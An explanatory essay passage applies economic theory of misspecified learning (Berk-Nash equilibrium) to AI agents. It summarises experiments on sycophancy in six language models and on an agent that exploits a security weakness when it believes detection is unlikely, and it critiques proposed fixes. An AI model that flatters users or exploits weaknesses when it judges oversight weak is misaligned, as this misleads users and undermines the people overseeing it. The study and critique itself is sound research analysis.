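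Pessimism helps only if the reward models disagree where they are wrong. If all ten learn from annotators who like flattery, all ten may give flattery 3 points. Every rule in the table would then produce flattery 69% of the time, and the models' agreement would suggest that nothing was wrong.

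## Agents whose own actions produce their evidence

A posterior predictive check needs data that could have counted against the model. Alice procrastinated whether or not anyone was modelling her, so a statistician could count her last-day finishes and reject a bad model. An assistant that acts on its own model affects which data it gets. If it never corrects users, it has no record of how they respond to corrections, so comparing its model with its records can't reveal a false belief about those responses.

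### Acting on the model that fits best

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes where this kind of learning can end up. Its agent considers a set of models of the world, which may all be false. The agent is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium when two conditions hold.

1. The agent acts in the best way according to its beliefs.
2. It believes only in models that fit the data from its own actions as well as any model it considers.

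They measure how badly a model fits by

misfit = sum over actions of (how often the agent takes the action) × (KL divergence between its real and predicted consequences).

An action the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so a model can be completely wrong about that action and still fit perfectly.

Berk-Nash equilibrium is named partly after Berk, who proved in 1966 that a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting models, and partly after Nash equilibrium, in which everyone acts in the best way given correct beliefs. The agent's behaviour may never settle, but Esponda and Pouzo prove that if it does, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) adds that many other processes of learning from one's own actions have stable outcomes of the same kind.

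### An assistant that always agrees

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. In its model of sycophancy, a user states a false belief, and the assistant either agrees or corrects the user. The user then approves of the answer or doesn't, and the assistant's goal is to get approval.

The assistant's model of users has a single number, θ. It predicts that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of corrections with probability 1 − θ. It therefore can't represent users who like both. The best-fitting value is

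θ = (share of answers that agree) × (approval rate for agreement) + (share that correct) × (1 − approval rate for corrections).

Suppose users really approve of agreement 90% of the time and of corrections 95% of the time.

| What the assistant does | Best-fitting θ | Predicted approval of agreement (really 90%) | Predicted approval of corrections (really 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0.90 | 90% | 10% |
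| Always corrects | 0.05 | 5% | 95% |
| Agrees 95% of the time, corrects at random otherwise | 0.86 | 86% | 14% |

The first two rows are both Berk-Nash equilibria. An assistant that always agrees predicts 900 approvals in 1,000 answers and gets about 900, so it passes a predictive check. It also predicts that users would dislike corrections. Users actually prefer them, but the assistant never makes one, so it never gets evidence against this prediction.

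In the third row, random corrections expose the error, because the model predicts about three approvals in 20 corrections and the developer sees about 19. But the assistant still concludes that agreeing is better, because no value of θ fits both kinds of answer and most of its data come from agreement. The developer has to change the model as well as the data. If each kind of answer had its own parameter, the assistant would learn from a few dozen corrections that users don't mind being corrected.

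### Errors that survive experience

Trying every action regularly doesn't guarantee correct beliefs either. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent, and her feedback has no effect. But she doesn't allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Students usually improve after a poor performance, so she credits her criticism for the improvement.

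Suppose she wants high second scores but loses 2 points of reputation for every point above average in a performance she criticises, or below average in one she praises. In equilibrium, she criticises every performance scoring below about 0.88, which is 81% of them. She believes that criticism raises the next score by 0.33 and that praise lowers it by 1.43.

Checking average scores would not reveal her mistake, because her model correctly predicts an average second score of 0 after either kind of feedback. Plotting second scores against first scores would reveal it. Her model predicts that better first scores lead to better second scores among the students she criticises, but the plot would show no relation. Her data contain the evidence against her model, unlike the records of an assistant that always agrees.

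Some wrong models do no harm. Suppose someone pays 8,000 in tax on an income of 40,000, and would pay 40 more on another 100 of income. If she thinks tax is a fixed share of income, she expects to pay only 20 more and works too much. If she thinks tax is a fixed amount plus a fixed share of income, she learns the correct 40 from small variations in her income. Esponda and Pouzo show that she then works exactly the right amount, although she is wrong about the tax at very different incomes.

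### Four patterns in six language models

Xu and colleagues tested their theory of sycophancy on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. They prompted each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" based on what had earned approval so far. Users made false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose to agree or correct. A program then approved the response with a fixed probability that depended on the choice. The researchers tested 100 combinations of these probabilities, each in ten runs of 50 rounds, and measured behaviour in the last fifth of each run.

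| Approval of agreement | Approval of corrections | Prediction of the theory | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Always agree | Agreed nearly every time |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Always correct | Hardly ever agreed |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Either habit can last | Varied widely between runs |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Switch back and forth | Switched most often |

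The last prediction follows from the single number θ. If users approve of 30% of agreements and 40% of corrections, an assistant that agrees for a while concludes that users would approve of 70% of corrections. It switches to corrections, sees users approve of 40% of them, and concludes that they would approve of 60% of agreements. An assistant with correct beliefs would choose whichever answer users approve of more.

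The experiment supports the four patterns, but not necessarily the explanation. An assistant could produce the same patterns without confusing honesty with agreement if it had a separate belief about each kind of answer, assumed 50% approval for anything it hadn't tried recently, and picked whatever looked best. It would usually stick with the kind it tried first if both did better than 50%, and keep switching if both did worse. Xu and colleagues compare their theory only with an assistant that knows the true approval rates, which no model could learn reliably from the ten most recent rounds it saw. Making the models try several corrections and then asking them to predict approval for each kind of answer would help separate the two explanations.

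The boundary at 50% also depends on the assumption that the two predicted probabilities add up to 100%. If they added up to 120%, the boundary would be at 60%. The assumption is reasonable when annotators choose between an agreeing answer and a correction, because one of the two must win. But the best-fitting θ is then correct however often the assistant agrees. The trap therefore applies to ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up, and not to the paired comparisons that developers use to train most reward models.

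### A false belief that prevents deception

Xu and colleagues also model an agent that can either report a security weakness, for a guaranteed 10 points, or exploit it. Exploiting it earns 100 points if nobody notices and loses 100 if the security system detects it. If the risk of detection is p, exploiting earns 100(1 − p) − 100p points on average, so reporting is better when p is above 45%. The agent knows the payoffs, but its beliefs about p are limited to a certain range.

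Suppose the real risk of detection is 80%, so reporting the weakness is better than exploiting it. If the agent's prior rules out any risk above 10%, its estimate stops at 10% and it keeps exploiting the weakness, however often it is detected. If the prior rules out any risk below 90%, the agent always reports. If the prior allows risks from 10% to 60%, the agent can settle on reporting, but it learns nothing about the risk while it reports, so an optimistic belief can survive and lead it to try exploiting the weakness again.

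A predictive check would easily catch the overconfident agent, which predicts it will be detected 10% of the time but is detected 80% of the time. The check wouldn't catch the pessimistic agent, which never exploits the weakness and so never tests its belief. That agent, which Xu and colleagues consider safe, therefore depends on the same kind of untested belief as the assistant that always agrees.

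The researchers wrote these beliefs into the prompts. The overconfident models' prompts described them as estimating the risk at less than 10% and rarely changing their minds, even after failures. These models exploited the weakness nearly every time, even when detection was certain. The pessimistic models, whose prompts put the risk above 90%, almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk. The models given the middle range behaved less consistently. They exploited the weakness less as the real risk rose, but often didn't stop once the risk passed 45%.

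This mostly shows that language models follow instructions. The pessimistic prompt also described safety as the model's highest priority, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the belief from the effect of that goal. The researchers also didn't train any of the models. They treat learning from a prompt as a stand-in for Bayesian updating, and cite theoretical work in support. But a belief that a model acquires in training might be harder to identify or limit than one in a prompt. The sycophancy experiment is more relevant to trained beliefs because its prompt didn't specify any beliefs, but it didn't measure the trained ones directly.

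The six models also date from 2024 and 2025, and three were smaller, cheaper versions. Developers have since released much stronger models, and these results don't show how the newer models would behave.

### Designing beliefs instead of rewards

Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should design an agent's beliefs instead of its rewards, so that it can't represent the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. They suggest three ways to do this. A developer could add a separate risk assessor that can't report a risk below a fixed minimum, train the model on more examples of failure and caution, or find and disable the parts of its network that represent low risk. The researchers didn't test any of these methods.

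The proposal doesn't remove the need to specify rewards. The 45% threshold comes from the payoffs of 100, −100 and 10. If success were worth 2,000 points, exploiting the weakness would look better than reporting it at any risk below about 95%, so an agent that believed the risk was 90% would still exploit it. Changing a reward can also offset a false belief. With a penalty of 1,000 instead of 100, exploiting the weakness at a believed risk of 10% is worth 90 − 100 = −10 points, so even the overconfident agent would report after it had learned from experience. Xu and colleagues say that beliefs, not the size of penalties, govern deception, but their experiment kept the payoffs fixed and varied only the real risk.

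Changing an agent's beliefs can have the same effect here as changing its rewards, as in the earlier example of the wife's insurance policy. Suppose the real risk is 10%. An agent that believes it is 90% values exploiting the weakness at −80 points, and an agent with the correct belief would assign the same value if the penalty were 1,700 points. The developer has to decide how strongly to discourage the action in either case.

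A false belief also has side effects that a larger penalty doesn't. If the owner asks the pessimistic agent how well her security system works, it will tell her that the system catches at least 90% of intruders when it catches 10%. She may then not fix it. A developer who wants to exclude beliefs has to consider every other task that uses them.

For sycophancy, the more promising change is to allow more beliefs, by letting the assistant estimate separately how often users approve of agreement and how often they approve of corrections. But this fixes only its predictions. If users do approve of agreement more often, an assistant with perfectly accurate beliefs will still flatter them, because its reward is their approval.

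### Collecting the missing evidence

The developer can have the assistant correct a random sample of mistaken users. This exploration does little harm when the worst outcome is an annoyed user. The cleaning robot should instead ask owners whether they mind losing their card houses, because finding out by experiment would mean destroying some.

Conclusions are less reliable when the agent chooses its own experiments. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) studies programs that use a model to choose which observations to collect next. A misspecified model can bias that choice and so distort the conclusions. Models that assume noisier observations reduce the bias. A developer who suspects the model is wrong should choose at least some of the tests without using it.

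She can also use data gathered by a different policy, such as records of human advisers who often correct people. She can learn from these how people respond to corrections without putting the assistant's users at risk, though people may take a correction better from a doctor than from a chatbot. She can then test whether the agent's beliefs still hold in held-out environments, which it doesn't encounter in training. For the assistant, these environments would have to include corrections, because a new group of users who hear only agreement could also approve 90% of the time.

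An agent that compares its model with a rival still needs new data. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) considers an agent that switches to a second model once the data favour it strongly enough. Suppose the assistant's second model has separate approval rates for agreement and corrections. After 1,000 agreements, both models predict 90% approval and fit equally well, so the assistant has no reason to switch. If it then made 20 corrections and 19 were approved, the data would favour the second model by more than 10¹⁵ to one.

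Bayesian updating can make an agent confident about a question that its data don't settle. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, describes a worker whose career is going badly. She may lack ability, or she may be able but in circumstances that exactly cancel out her efforts. Both explanations fit her record equally well. Jin proves that she comes to blame her ability, because that explanation requires one coincidence and the other requires two. If her circumstances are the real cause, more of the same evidence makes her more confident in the wrong explanation.

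### The same gap in checks on rewards

A learned reward can have this problem too. Suppose a language model corrects mistaken users in one answer out of 1,000, and annotators compare two of its answers to each prompt. Only about 20 of 10,000 comparisons will pair a correction with an agreeing answer. A serious error about corrections would hardly show in the average, as with the one flattened card house in 1,000 cleanings, and tuning the model towards agreement would make such comparisons even rarer. Similarly, a designer who checks a driving reward by watching the trained car sees only the situations that the car gets into.

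People can fill this gap more easily for rewards than for predictions. An annotator can judge a correction written by a person, even if no model would have produced it, just as people can judge a crash that never happened. But users who are asked how they would respond to a correction can only forecast their own behaviour. To test the assistant's prediction, someone has to correct users and see what they do.
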